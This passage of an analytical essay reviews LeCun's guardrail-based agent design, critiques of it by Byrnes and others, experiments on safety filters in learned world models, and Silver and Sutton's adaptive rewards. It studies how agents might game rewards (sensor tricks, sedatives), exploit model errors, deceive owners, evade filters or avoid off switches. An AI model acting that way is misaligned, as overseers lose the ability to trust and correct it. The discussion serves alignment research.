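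Uncertainty complicates both versions. X's guardrail cost of 3 might be an average over ten equally likely futures, with a cost of 0 in nine of them and 30 in the one where the guest steps backwards. LeCun's design allows planning for the average case or the worst case. In the worst case X scores 2 + 30$w$, so it loses to Y at any weight above about 0.23. But a planner that considers enough futures will find one in which somebody gets hurt, whichever plan it chooses. It also cannot consider every future, because 20 steps that can each go two ways produce more than a million. LeCun would have the agent search only some of them, so it may miss the dangerous one.

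Neither a weight nor a hard constraint helps if the guardrail cost is computed from a wrong representation of the situation. If the guest is a child in a cardboard costume and the robot's perception module represents the child as furniture, the guardrail cost of X is 0, so X scores 2 at every weight and satisfies the hard constraint. A planner also tends to find such errors, for the same reason that it finds flaws in a trained reward model. Harm that would come after the last predicted state is another problem, because only the learned critic can predict it. LeCun's list of unsolved problems in the lecture includes how to learn cost modules and how to prevent bad plans where the world model is uncertain.

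It is unclear whether LeCun intends the guardrails to be weighted terms or constraints. In the 2022 equations, the intrinsic terms are immutable, but the configurator can change their weights. If it lowered $w$ from 3 to 2, the robot would switch from Y to X without any change to the guardrail itself. LeCun saw part of this danger and suggested that the configurator should only reweight the intrinsic terms, since anything more complex could make the drives and guardrails hard to control. But he also called the configurator the most mysterious part of the proposal and left open how it would learn to break a task into subgoals. Since then he has usually said that the agent will pursue its objective "subject to" guardrails, wording that suggests the constraints his strongest safety claims require.

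### Why LeCun thinks the design is safe

*Steering the future of AI* (Digital Watch, 2025) transcribes a conversation at a 2025 conference in which LeCun contrasted his agents with language models. He said that a language model's only objective comes from its prompt, and that what the model does with the prompt depends on its training. An agent of his design could do nothing except pursue its objective within its guardrails, so he calls it safe by construction. He added that nobody yet knows how to design or train the guardrails so that the agent avoids dangerous actions, but he considers the problem solvable.

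A month later he described what the guardrails might be. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, had proposed giving AI something like a mother's instinct to care for her child, because he doubts that people can keep a more intelligent machine subservient. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, LeCun called this a simplified version of his own approach. His guardrails would include submission to humans, empathy, and many simple rules, such as not running people over and not swinging an arm near people, especially while holding a kitchen knife. He compares the guardrails to instincts that evolution hard-wired into animals, including the parental instinct, which also leads people to protect helpless creatures of other species.

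The comparison with instinct supports the idea that fixed drives can produce kindness, and Byrnes agrees on this point, but it does not show how to write those drives. LeCun and Hinton also disagree about which instinct to copy, since LeCun endorses submission and Hinton does not.

LeCun also compares AI to aviation. He says an AI system is about as likely to do something dangerous to at least some people as the next jetliner someone boards is to blow up. Jetliners are safe because engineers spent decades refining them, and he expects the same to happen with AI. The moderator, Nicholas Thompson of *The Atlantic*, objected that aviation is one of the most heavily regulated industries in the world and AI is hardly regulated. LeCun answered that AI for medical diagnosis or driver assistance already has to pass tests and get government approval, and that chatbots face no such rules because they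 are unlikely to do major harm.

The jetliner forecast is about machines that nobody has built, and it assumes that engineers will have decades of failures to learn from and will survive all of them. LeCun supports this assumption by arguing that progress will be gradual. He expects systems at the level of a rat or a cat before any at the level of a person, which would leave time to work out how to make them safe. Byrnes's premise about foresight challenges that last step, because a human-level agent, unlike a cat-level one, would anticipate its engineers' corrections.

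In the Harvard lecture, LeCun also compared designing objectives for AI to making laws, which he sees as objectives for "human and superhuman entities". But legislatures amend laws when people find loopholes, and courts decide what they mean in unforeseen cases. An immutable guardrail can't be amended or reinterpreted while the agent is running. Engineers could rewrite it for the next version, as long as the current version doesn't prevent them.

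LeCun would solve the alignment problem by trial and error in sandboxes, sealed environments where a failure does no harm outside. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, asked him about a series of incidents that included OpenAI's agents hacking the company Hugging Face in July 2026. He called them "totally preventable", blamed sandboxes that were "leaky and horribly designed", and said the agents had done exactly what people asked of them. Better sandboxes might well have prevented the incidents, but LeCun's own method also depends on sandboxes that don't leak. His account of the agents also matches Byrnes's first premise, which describes a machine that causes harm by doing exactly what people asked.

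### What AMI Labs has said about guardrails

LeCun is now pursuing the design at AMI Labs, for which he raised a reported $1 billion, according to Dina. In a statement on its website, AMI lists "controllable and safe" among the four properties it wants its systems to have. Its agents are to plan "subject to safety guardrails", and AMI hopes to use them in fields such as industrial control, robotics and healthcare. AMI does not name a guardrail in the statement or explain how it would build or test one. It promises open publications, so outsiders may eventually be able to judge the guardrails.

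Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026) describes two papers from May as the most significant research from LeCun's group since he founded AMI. Both examine whether a learned world model is accurate, and every guardrail depends on that accuracy. In the first, David Klindt, LeCun and Randall Balestriero proved that under certain conditions a training method called LeJEPA recovers the true variables behind what the agent sees, such as an object's position and speed. Under the same conditions, planning with the learned variables gives the same actions as planning with the true ones.

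This partly answers the worry that the numbers in an agent's internal state, as in MuZero, may not represent anything real. The method recovers the true variables only up to a rotation, so each learned number may mix several of them, and someone would have to separate those variables before writing a rule about one of them. The method also depends on two demanding conditions, that the true variables follow a bell-curve distribution and that the training data cover the possible states roughly evenly.

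The three researchers tested the method on a simulated robot arm with two joints and scored how well it recovered the joint angles, with 1 meaning perfect recovery. The score was about 0.95 when the training data covered the arm's positions evenly. It never exceeded 0.5 when the data came from an agent trained by RL to reach goals, because such an agent keeps to a narrow range of positions. An agent that learns mostly from its own purposeful behaviour could therefore have a poor model of the unusual states where a guardrail matters most.

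### Byrnes on the missing code

*LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2023) is a detailed reply to the 2022 paper. Byrnes shares many of LeCun's assumptions about how AGI will work, and he thinks the architecture could lead to a kind and controllable AI. But LeCun gives no code for the intrinsic cost, and Byrnes argues that the drives LeCun suggests would make the agent dangerous.

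Three of those drives are hunger, pain and curiosity, and each gives the agent a reason to seek power, as almost any goal does. For instance, an agent that dislikes a low battery will want to make sure people can never refuse to recharge it. Removing these drives would not solve the problem, because the agent may need curiosity to learn at all, and useful goals such as designing a better solar cell also give it a reason to seek power.

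LeCun's social drives are supposed to counteract this. The paper describes them in only a few phrases, so Byrnes had to guess how they would work. In his version, people watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions, such as whether nearby humans are feeling joy and whether a human is praising the robot. Engineers combine the ratings into one score, with pain counting against it. They then train a network to predict the score and freeze that network inside the intrinsic cost. A room full of people strapped down on heroin drips and thanking the robot could then get the best rating on every question.

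Byrnes expects the critic to misjudge some plans that are unlike any the agent has tried. He also expects the frozen network to have the same weakness as other trained reward models. For example, a robot that enjoys films of happy people might start editing them and find that a certain distorted texture pleases it far more than any real person does. The robot could then become dangerous to anyone who wanted to turn the film off.

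In the comments on the post, Byrnes distinguished the claim that LeCun's proposal as written would almost certainly produce AIs that want to kill people from the claim that nobody has a better proposal that gives strong reason to think otherwise. The second claim is easier to defend, because the first depends on how Byrnes interprets a few vague phrases. He also thinks the proposal is easy to improve. One reader suggested scoring each outcome by how people today would judge it if they were well informed and not manipulated, but conceded that it might be hard to direct even an AI smart enough to understand this standard towards it.

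Byrnes's critique applies less to LeCun's simple rules, because engineers can measure an arm's speed and its distance from the nearest person. A robot with a rule about knives is safer than one without, but no list of such rules would stop an AGI from deceiving its owners. To prevent that, LeCun relies on submission and empathy, and Byrnes's objection applies fully to both. For instance, if the code measured submission by the share of commands the agent obeys, the agent could improve its score by persuading people to give only easy commands.

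Byrnes argues that the intrinsic cost matters too much to be left as sketchy as the rest of a vision paper. If someone proposed to bioengineer a new intelligent species and gave only a few sentences to whether it would care about people, he says, nobody would treat that as one detail among many. He thinks work on the rest of the program should stop until somebody solves this problem, because otherwise researchers could end up knowing how to build a callous AGI but not a friendly one. He guesses that the human equivalent of the intrinsic cost would take only hundreds of lines of pseudocode, or perhaps a few thousand, but nobody knows what they are.

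### A fixed guardrail and a changing world model

One reader pointed out that the intrinsic cost would receive the internal state that the perception module and world model produce, not raw video as in Byrnes's reconstruction. Byrnes agreed that this might help the frozen network cope with new scenes. But using the state would make rating harder, because it also reflects how the agent is thinking about what it sees. If someone feels physically well but is distressed, the right rating may depend on whether the agent has the wellness or the distress in mind, and raters cannot tell that from a list of numbers.

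He also asked how an immutable cost could read a state whose meaning keeps changing. Suppose a guardrail reads one number in the state as the distance to the nearest person. After further training, the world model may use that number for something else and represent distance with a combination of other numbers. The unchanged guardrail would then be checking the wrong thing.

Roman Leventov, another participant in the discussion, replied that immutability is a matter of degree. Engineers could slow down the learning of the world model's high-level concepts so that they change only between versions of the AI, which would give people time to adjust the guardrails. He suggested that these concepts should perhaps not change much in any five-year period. That would protect the guardrails, but researchers want an AGI so that it can discover new things, and an AGI whose basic concepts barely changed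 for five years would be bad at that.

Another reader doubted that immutable guardrails would be enough, even if the meanings stayed fixed. An agent that expects to feel bad about some harm can arrange for it to happen out of sight, much as a ruler can forbid his staff to report atrocities to him. The guardrail would be intact but would never receive the information that would trigger it. The same loophole exists in Byrnes's own account of social drives, where an agent can escape a penalty by avoiding a thought.

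### Vendrov's case for readable plans

Ivan Vendrov had given LeCun's design a more favourable reading in *Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence* (2022), written soon after LeCun's paper appeared. He thinks it would be much easier to see what such an agent plans to do, because it plans explicitly and its world model only predicts. Researchers who learned to read the predicted states could check a plan for catastrophes before the agent carried it out. A very capable agent might learn to get around the check, but he thinks the design gives the people checking it a big advantage.

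One reader objected that the trained world model would still be as hard to understand as any other network. Vendrov answered that the design at least provides a clear reason for each action, which is that the agent predicted a low cost. An agent without a planner offers no such explanation. Another commenter agreed that interpretability looked even worse for other designs, but wrote that it looked "extraordinarily hard if not impossible" for this one. Bush and colleagues later read an agent's plans in Sokoban, which gives Vendrov some support, though moves on a grid are much easier to read than a plan that involves people.

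Vendrov's argument also requires the modules to stay separate, and he acknowledged that they might not. If engineers train them together, the world model or the configurator could start to make decisions, and the plan would no longer explain what the agent does. Mode-1 policies pose a similar problem, because once a skill has become a habit, the agent carries it out without a plan that anyone could read.

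He compares the safety work to that on self-driving cars. Engineers can understand and debug each part of such a car separately, but only extensive testing reveals how the parts interact with one another and with the road. He expects the same of LeCun's agents, because simple fixed drives combined with a powerful world model will produce behaviour that nobody can predict from the design. He therefore puts more faith in simulations, deliberate attempts to make the agent misbehave and checks on its plans than in getting the cost function right. Another commenter thought he was giving up too early, since programmers choose the drives and the training environment and can influence what the agent wants.

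Testing on this scale would be expensive. Vendrov cites a rule of thumb from computing that each additional "nine" of reliability costs ten times as much. By that rule, going from 99 percent to 99.9999 percent would cost 10,000 times as much, and he suspects that AI safety could be worse. The risk of disaster from a deployment would depend largely on how much power the owners gave the agent, how far ahead they let it plan and how well they checked it. Every company with such an agent would have to pay for the checks, and he thinks getting them all to do so would take a very high level of coordination.

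Vendrov's reading is favourable only by comparison. In the comments he called the architecture "definitely dangerous by default". He expected that people would probably have to give up on making the agent want the right things and rely instead on its record in tests and a supervising system that could switch it off.

### Leventov's proposed repairs

Leventov turned his replies to Byrnes into a separate post, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023). His most concrete proposal is an "Altruism Controller", a module that keeps statistics on how much social drives and self-interested drives, such as saving power, contribute to each plan. The normal balance between the two depends on the level of planning. When a robot opens a cabinet to look for a knife, efficiency should dominate, but its plan for the whole day should mostly serve the people around it.

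Suppose that concern for people usually accounts for 80 percent of the cost reduction that makes the robot prefer one daily plan to another, and that one morning the figure is 10 percent. The controller would flag the plan, and the robot would reconsider it at a higher level or reconfigure its actor to propose kinder plans. This could catch an agent whose selfish drives had started to dominate, but not one whose social drives were mistaken. The robot with the heroin drips would pass because nearly all of its plan's appeal would come from its measure of human joy. Leventov concedes that the controller could fail unexpectedly and that the agent could tamper with it, though he adds that an agent able to do that could also tamper with the intrinsic cost.

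His more ambitious remedy for mistaken drives is to add components to the critic that judge whether a plan shows sound ethics, science, psychology and reasoning about evidence. The aim is for the agent to understand a phrase like "make people happy" as people do. He admits that people disagree about these subjects, that the work might need something like the Manhattan Project, and that a network may not be able to learn them from examples. He also expects that society would have to give AIs the right external incentives, as it does with people.

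A commenter asked what code any of this would correspond to. To set aside human disagreement, the commenter imagined that only the opinion of one person, Alice, counted, and that she was sure she could recognize good philosophy and good physics. Even then, the commenter had no idea what code to write. Leventov responded with another post, proposing to train the agent on the outputs of a language model that plays an "exemplary actor". That would give the programmers something definite to build, but much of the agent's good behaviour would then come from a system that learned by imitating people, and LeCun designed the architecture as an alternative to such systems.

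## How guardrails in learned world models have performed in tests

Other researchers have tested fixed safety limits, similar to LeCun's guardrails, on small agents with learned world models. Most of these agents control robots that do one simple task. The limits have prevented many accidents of the kinds that the designers specified in advance.

### A cost limit inside the agent

*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) added a safety cost to Dreamer, a family of agents that practise inside their world models, and cited LeCun's 2022 paper as a precedent. Simulated robots had to reach a target without hitting other objects, and the benchmark's own code assigned a cost to unsafe events. The world model learned to predict this cost along with the reward, and a second critic learned to estimate the cost still to come.

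They enforced the limit in two ways. The first is a constraint on planning. The planner samples action sequences, keeps those whose predicted cost is below the limit and chooses among them by reward. If too few qualify, it ranks all the sequences by lowest cost, so the robot still has something to do when no plan is permitted. The second is a penalty whose weight adjusts itself. The agent maximizes

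$$J_R - \lambda\,(J_C - b)$$

where $J_R$ is the total reward it expects, $J_C$ the total cost, $b$ the limit and $\lambda$ the weight. Training raises $\lambda$ while the cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below. The designer no longer has to guess a weight, but the limit applies only to the average. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that an agent can meet such a limit and still cause a few severe accidents.

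On five tasks with camera input, the penalty version earned about as much reward as comparable model-based agents, with 94.3 percent lower measured safety violations. Like LeCun's Mode-1, this version acts without a search, so the result shows that training can instil a limit but is weaker evidence that checking plans before acting works. In a task with moving obstacles, a planner that used the real simulator as its world model still struggled to stay safe. Huang and colleagues attributed this to its short planning horizon and its lack of a critic to predict later violations.

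### Filters that override an action

A safety filter checks each action before the robot carries it out, without changing how the agent plans. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) built one for accidents that are hard to define in code, such as spilling Skittles from an open bag. They recorded 1,300 runs of a robot arm handling the bag, including 150 demonstrations of spills, and labelled the failures by hand. They then trained a classifier to recognize a spill from the world model's internal state.

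Once the sweets are on the table it is too late to act, so the filter must also recognize states from which a spill is unavoidable. It learns a safety value for each state by practising in the world model:

$$V(z) = \min\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z')\}$$

Here $\ell(z)$ is the classifier's score for state $z$, which is negative for a failure, and $z'$ is the predicted state after action $a$. If the present state scores 0.8 but even the best action leads to a state with $V = -0.3$, then the present state's $V$ is also −0.3, and the robot can no longer avoid failure. Before each action, the filter computes $V$ for the resulting state. If it is too low, a backup policy trained to keep $V$ high takes over.

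In a simulated test, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. In one recorded accident, the safety value turned negative at step 14, while the classifier detected the failure at step 28, when the red blocks had fallen. Over 50 runs, the filter reduced failures from 36 to 20 percent and raised successes from 64 to 80 percent. Another filter, which blocked any action whose estimated risk exceeded a threshold, was hard to tune. At a threshold of 0.1, 28 percent of runs failed and 68 percent succeeded. At 0.05, failures fell only to 22 percent, and successes fell to 8 percent.

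For the real arm, Nakamura and colleagues deliberately trained a careless policy, using demonstrations in which they had sealed the bag. It spilled Skittles from an open bag in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills were of a single sweet. The filter also worked on Skittles bags of other colours but failed on two kinds of M&M's bag. M&M's bags are stiffer, and the world model had never learned how they move.

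Nakamura and colleagues conclude that a filter can protect only against outcomes its world model can predict, so the training data must include some accidents. Such data is easy to collect when the accidents involve sweets, but developers could not collect examples of an AGI seizing power.

### How a planner exploits errors in its world model

A planner that keeps the plans with the lowest predicted costs favours those whose cost the world model underestimates. Many planners then sample new plans close to the ones they kept, which can move the search further into the region where the model is wrong. If that region is far from the training data, the errors grow. When the robot carries out the chosen plan, the real cost is higher than predicted.

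*Search or Scoring?* (2026) analyses how this selection depends on the number of plans. Suppose $N$ plans are equally good in reality, and the errors in their predicted costs are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. On average, the lowest predicted cost is then below the true cost by as much as

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$$

This comes to about 3.0$\sigma$ for 100 plans and 4.3$\sigma$ for 10,000. Real errors are less regular, because they depend on the action and increase with distance from the training data.

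*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation as a reversal, in which the model rates one way of behaving above another that is better in reality. By this definition, optimism alone does not prove exploitation, because overestimating every plan by the same amount leaves their ranking unchanged. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026), several planners predicted returns about 2 points higher than they received when they looked 10 steps ahead, and about 2.5 points higher at 30 steps. But training the value estimate would produce some optimism even without exploitation, and a planner that used the model's gradients was about as optimistic as those that sampled plans.

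Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, tested a simulated car that had to avoid an obstacle. An optimizer chose the car's actions and adjusted the world model's predictions, within limits, to make the future look as safe as possible. When it was restricted to predictions that resembled the training data, the resulting safety value wrongly rated 5.9 percent of unsafe states as safe. Without that restriction, the figure was 31.8 percent. The optimizer had found implausible internal states from which the car always escaped. An ordinary planner has less freedom because it can reach such states only through its choice of actions.

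A safety filter trained in a world model can miss hazards that are absent from the model's training data. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on drives that never entered one of two forbidden zones. When the model predicted a drive into that zone, the imagined car teleported to a safe place. A filter trained on such predictions will learn to treat driving into the zone as harmless.

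More data does not always help. In *Learning from World Feedback* (2026), going from 25 to 400 training episodes reduced the model's average error by a factor of 3.4 but made no measurable difference to the reward. Average error can be a poor guide because the plans a planner chooses are not typical, so the model's error on them can differ from its average error.

### What ensembles and worst-case planning recover

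The usual remedy is an ensemble, a set of networks that learn the same prediction task separately. They tend to agree where they have plenty of data and disagree where they are extrapolating. *World Models* describes an agent called MOPO that subtracts a multiple of this uncertainty from its imagined rewards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives a planning score that also includes a safety cost:

$$\sum_t \gamma^t\,(r_t - 5c_t - u_t)$$

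where $r_t$ is the predicted reward, $c_t$ the safety cost and $u_t$ the disagreement. Suppose two one-step plans have no safety cost. One promises a reward of 10 with a disagreement of 8, and the other promises 6 with a disagreement of 1. The first scores 2 and the second scores 5, so the planner picks the less exciting plan.

Seo and colleagues' filter instead treats any predicted step on which the networks disagree by more than a threshold as a failure, and avoids it as it would a labelled accident. They set the threshold using ordinary runs held out of training. In their simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. Over 1,000 starting positions, the arm failed 41 percent of the time without a filter, 30 percent with an ordinary filter and 20 percent with theirs. The success rates were 58, 68 and 72 percent, respectively. Their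 filter intervened about five times as often as the ordinary one, and 8 percent of its runs ended without success or failure, compared with 1 percent.

The networks in an ensemble can also all make the same wrong prediction. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) put a slippery patch on a simulated road, where the car went 1.5 times as fast as it had in training. The networks' predictions stayed similar to one another on the patch, and the car hit an obstacle. Cao and Bansal's filter instead compares each prediction with what the robot observes next. If recent predictions have been wrong, the filter checks states within a similar margin of error around the next prediction and evaluates the action by the worst of them. On the slippery patch, the prediction error rose quickly enough for the filter to steer the car away from the obstacle.

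Cao and Bansal also replayed recorded throws on a real robot arm that tips a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, using a world model trained on 350 successful throws and 150 failures. When the camera images arrived late, the best rival filter rescued half as many bad throws as theirs. In a simulated task with similar disturbances, the ensemble filter had the fewest failures, but largely because it kept stopping the robot from finishing. They acknowledge that their method is reactive. It becomes cautious only after detecting errors, which is too late if the first error is catastrophic.

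A filter can be cautious earlier by searching for the worst outcome that the world model considers plausible. Seo and Bajcsy tested this with a simulated arm that slides one block onto another, while the block's weight and friction vary in ways the robot cannot see. The simulator labelled the failures. With one of their task policies, the results were:

| Safety filter | Failures | Successes |
|---|---|---|
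| None | 54% | 44% |
| Judges the average predicted future | 54% | 45% |
| Judges the worst of several sampled futures | 50% | 46% |
| Searches for the worst plausible future | 19% | 73% |
| Same search, with implausible futures allowed | 43% | 0% |

LeCun suggested that an agent could plan for the worst case while examining only some possible futures. In this test, sampling a few futures hardly helped, because the harmful ones were rarely among them. A deliberate search found them, but without a good test of which futures were plausible, the robot never completed the task. On a real arm serving fried eggs, the same method reduced the failure rate from 44 to 13 percent.

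### A hazard that the internal state leaves out

All these filters read the world model's internal state, so they cannot react to anything the state omits. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) found such an omission in a JEPA world model from a 2026 paper that LeCun co-wrote. A planner used the model to steer a ball through a simulated maze that contained a randomly placed block. The camera images showed the block, but the model's internal state did not preserve it.

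Mootz and colleagues labelled an action hazardous if the ball would touch a wall or the block during the action or while braking afterwards. When a filter rejected an action, the ball braked. They set each filter's threshold to accept about 2 percent of hazardous actions, then tested the filter on 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position. In each pair, the same action was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other.

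A filter that read the ordinary world model's state could not distinguish the two scenes in any pair. Adding the safety labels to the world model's training raised the share it got right to only 10 percent. A separate encoder, trained on the safety labels alone, raised it to 86 percent. With the planner running, the filters performed as follows:

| What the filter reads | Goals reached | Runs ending at a wall | Runs ending at the block |
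|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 72% | 37% | 11% |
| Ordinary world model's state | 39% | 1% | 3% |
| State trained with safety labels | 32% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate safety encoder | 72% | 6% | 1% |

The first two filters avoided most collisions by refusing many safe moves, which often stopped the ball before it reached its goal. The filter on the ordinary state met its statistical target by accepting only 1.8 percent of hazards overall, but it accepted 15.3 percent of the hazards that the block caused. A guardrail can therefore pass a test of its average error rate and still miss one kind of harm much more often.

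LeCun's cost module would use the same state that the agent plans with, and that arrangement performed poorly in this experiment. Adding a separate safety encoder would be a small change to his design. The encoder would still need labels for every hazard, and Mootz and colleagues tested it in only one maze with one world model.

### Planning in V-JEPA 2 and its successors

Meta's *V-JEPA 2* (2025) put a version of LeCun's planning method on real robots. A user supplies an image of the goal, and the planner looks for the actions $\hat a_{1:T}$ that minimize

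$$\lVert P(\hat a_{1:T};\, s_k, z_k) - z_g \rVert_1$$

where $P$ is the world model's prediction $T$ steps ahead from the robot's position $s_k$ and the encoded camera image $z_k$, and $z_g$ is the encoded goal image.

This objective has no guardrail term, just a task cost that measures only the last predicted state. If the robot bumped into someone on the way to the goal, the task cost would not increase unless the bump changed that prediction.

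Later planners of this type also minimize distance to a goal. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) addresses how to measure that distance, which, according to *VJEPA* (2026), is meant to approximate the value of a state for reaching the goal. *RoboJEPA* (2026) studies how such models improve with more computing power, and its planner still searches for the actions that end closest to the goal image. Neither planner's objective includes a guardrail, so their successes are not evidence that LeCun's design is safe. The omission doesn't suggest that guardrails would fail, since these projects set out to show that the planning works.

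### Harms that nobody has labelled

Almost all of these limits required someone to define an accident, either in a simulator's code or by labelling examples. *AnySafe* (2025) makes this easier by letting a user specify an unsafe state with a picture while the robot is running. But a picture cannot specify deception, because a person who believes a false answer looks the same as one who believes a true answer.

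Filters that treat unfamiliar situations as failures can sometimes work without labels. Seo and colleagues trained one on 1,000 safe drives and no examples of the forbidden region, and it distinguished safe from unsafe states with 94 percent accuracy, averaged over the two classes. The approach worked less well in the block-pulling task, where a filter trained only on successful runs had a 28 percent failure rate, compared with 20 percent for the filter that also had labelled accidents.

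However, deception can be familiar to an agent. An agent with long experience of conversation could accurately predict how a listener would react to a lie, and the models in an ensemble would agree on the prediction. *Towards Safe World Models* points out more generally that a planner with perfectly accurate predictions can still fail if its objective omits a harm, and that extra caution about uncertainty does not fix the omission. Treating everything unfamiliar as a failure would also rule out many of the inventions that people want from an AGI.

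The filter experiments were also easier than the AGI case because no task policy had learned to get past its filter. Training an agent with the filter in place could teach it to evade the filter, just as training can teach an agent to evade a probe that influences its reward.

The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) regards these filters as useful safeguards that lack strict guarantees. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes to supply such guarantees through proof. Developers would need a model of the world, a precise specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that shows, with a stated degree of assurance, that the AI meets the specification in that model. The model would have to cover every effect of the AI that matters to the specification, and overestimate the range of possibilities wherever it could not be exact.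 The main objection is that the proof applies only to the model, not the world. If the model omits how people respond to persuasion, or the specification omits deceit, an AI could pass verification and still deceive people. Writing that specification is also close to the problem that Byrnes says nobody has solved. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (February 2026), learned world models that a verifier can analyse were still a vision for the next generation of agents, though the paper cited partial results, including methods that measure how much error a simplified model introduces.

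## David Silver and Richard Sutton's rewards that adapt to user feedback

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) proposes a reward function that keeps changing as users react to what the agent does. This is nearly the opposite of what LeCun wants, which is a cost function that nothing can alter once the agent starts learning. The paper, written as a chapter for an MIT Press book, is mostly about capability and has only a few paragraphs on safety.

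Silver and Sutton argue that AI is running out of useful human data and that relying on human judges limits its progress. An expert who rates a plan before anyone has tried it will give low ratings to good ideas they don't appreciate, so an agent trained on those ratings cannot get far beyond what experts already know. Silver and Sutton would instead base reward on "grounded" signals, which measure what happened after the agent acted. A science agent, for example, might earn reward for the measured strength of a new material. People can also supply grounded signals, such as a user's report that a cake they ate was tasty. A chef's approval of the recipe beforehand would not be grounded, because it only predicts the result.

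A single signal, such as profit, would be a poor goal for an assistant meant to do whatever its user wants. Silver and Sutton therefore sketch a way to choose and combine signals for each user, and add that other approaches may also work.

### The two loops

They describe the scheme in words, but it can also be written as two nested optimizations. Let $x_t$ be the measurements available at time $t$, $g$ the user's stated goal, and $r_\theta(x_t, g)$ the output of a neural network with adjustable weights $\theta$. That output is the agent's reward. The inner loop trains the agent's behaviour $\pi$ to earn as much of it as possible:

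$$\pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r_\theta(x_t, g)\Big]$$

The outer loop adjusts the network so that an agent trained on its rewards will please the user:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[F]$$

where $F$ is the user's feedback, such as a satisfaction rating.

The inner loop can run continuously without human help because its signals come from sensors and exam results. The outer loop updates only when a user reacts, so a little human feedback could direct a lot of autonomous learning. But the outer loop's task is harder, because judging whether new weights are better requires knowing how an agent trained on them would behave and how the user would feel about it. The blog essay *Experience Is More Than Reward* criticizes Silver and Sutton for not explaining how this would work, for instance which signal should take priority when two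 conflict.

Silver and Sutton use fitness as an example. Suppose a user types "improve my fitness" and the network adds up three numbers, each with a weight of 1 at first: the fall in resting heart rate in beats per minute, the extra hours of sleep a night, and the extra steps a day in thousands. Long walks at dawn and dusk would lower the user's heart rate by 2, reduce sleep by an hour and add 8,000 steps, for a score of 2 − 1 + 8 = 9. Short runs with an earlier bedtime would score 4 + 1 + 3 = 8, so the agent recommends the walks. After a month the user is exhausted and gives a low rating. The outer loop doubles the weight on sleep, which lowers the walks to 8 and raises the runs to 9, so the agent now recommends the runs.

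The design works as intended in this example, although the rating did not show which weight was wrong. Cutting the weight on steps to 0.7 would also have put the runs ahead, by 7.1 to 6.6. The two corrections could lead to different advice later.

A more inventive agent would consider other plans. The table adds two, both adapted from examples in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes's (2025) reply to the chapter. Strapping the user's step tracker to a paint shaker adds 40,000 steps, and giving the user a strong sedative every night adds four hours of recorded sleep.

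| Plan | All weights 1 | Sleep 2 | Sleep 2, steps 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long walks | 9 | 8 | 0.8 |
| Short runs, earlier bedtime | 8 | 9 | 6.3 |
| Tracker on a paint shaker | 40 | 40 | 4 |
| Nightly sedative | 4 | 8 | 8 |

Once the agent finds the paint shaker plan, that plan scores far higher than the others. The user notices and complains, and the outer loop cuts the weight on steps to a tenth, which gives the sedative the highest score. If the user wakes up feeling rested, at least for a while, the next rating will be high and the outer loop will leave the weights alone, so the feedback will have replaced a trick the user could see with one the user likes.

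### What Silver and Sutton claim about safety

Silver and Sutton accept that learning from experience will increase some risks. Agents that act alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and agents that stop reasoning in human terms may be harder to interpret. But they also expect some safety benefits.

David Silver and Richard Sutton's main argument is that a bad reward function can "often be incrementally corrected" by trial and error. They take the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an AI that maximizes paperclip production, and argue that signs of human concern would change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. Silver made the same argument on DeepMind's podcast, where he imagined a system that detects people's distress and happiness and changes its mix of signals when they become upset. He added that he did not claim to have the answers and that making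 this safe would take an enormous amount of research.

Silver and Sutton compare adapting rewards to user feedback with how people set goals for one another and revise them when somebody games the system. They note that this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment. The comparison also assumes that whoever sets the goals has the power to change them, as when an employer can rewrite a bonus scheme because the sales staff cannot stop it.

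Silver and Sutton also expect that an agent that keeps learning will cope with change. It could work around broken hardware, adjust to a pandemic, or notice that its behaviour is upsetting people and stop. But an agent that detects distress will try to relieve it only if something in its reward has made it care. Byrnes gives the example of watching a man called Ahmed queue for ice cream. The observer learns what Ahmed wants and where the queue leads, but has no reason to join it unless they want ice cream too. An agent that is good at working around broken hardware could also work around an off switch in the same way.

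Finally, Silver and Sutton suggest that the time things take in the physical world may slow AI self-improvement. A new drug, for example, needs trials no matter how capable its designer is. This is plausible for drugs, but it does less to slow anything an agent can practise on a computer, including much of AI research. Their own example of learning from experience, DeepMind's AlphaProof, started with about a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more by interacting with proof-checking software.

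### Why Byrnes thinks the outer loop would fail

Byrnes interprets Silver and Sutton's outer loop as a small RL algorithm inside the reward function. The user trains it with "good" and "bad" buttons, and it sets the weights on perhaps 100 signals, such as the user's body mass index or a company's profits. He admits this may not be what they meant.

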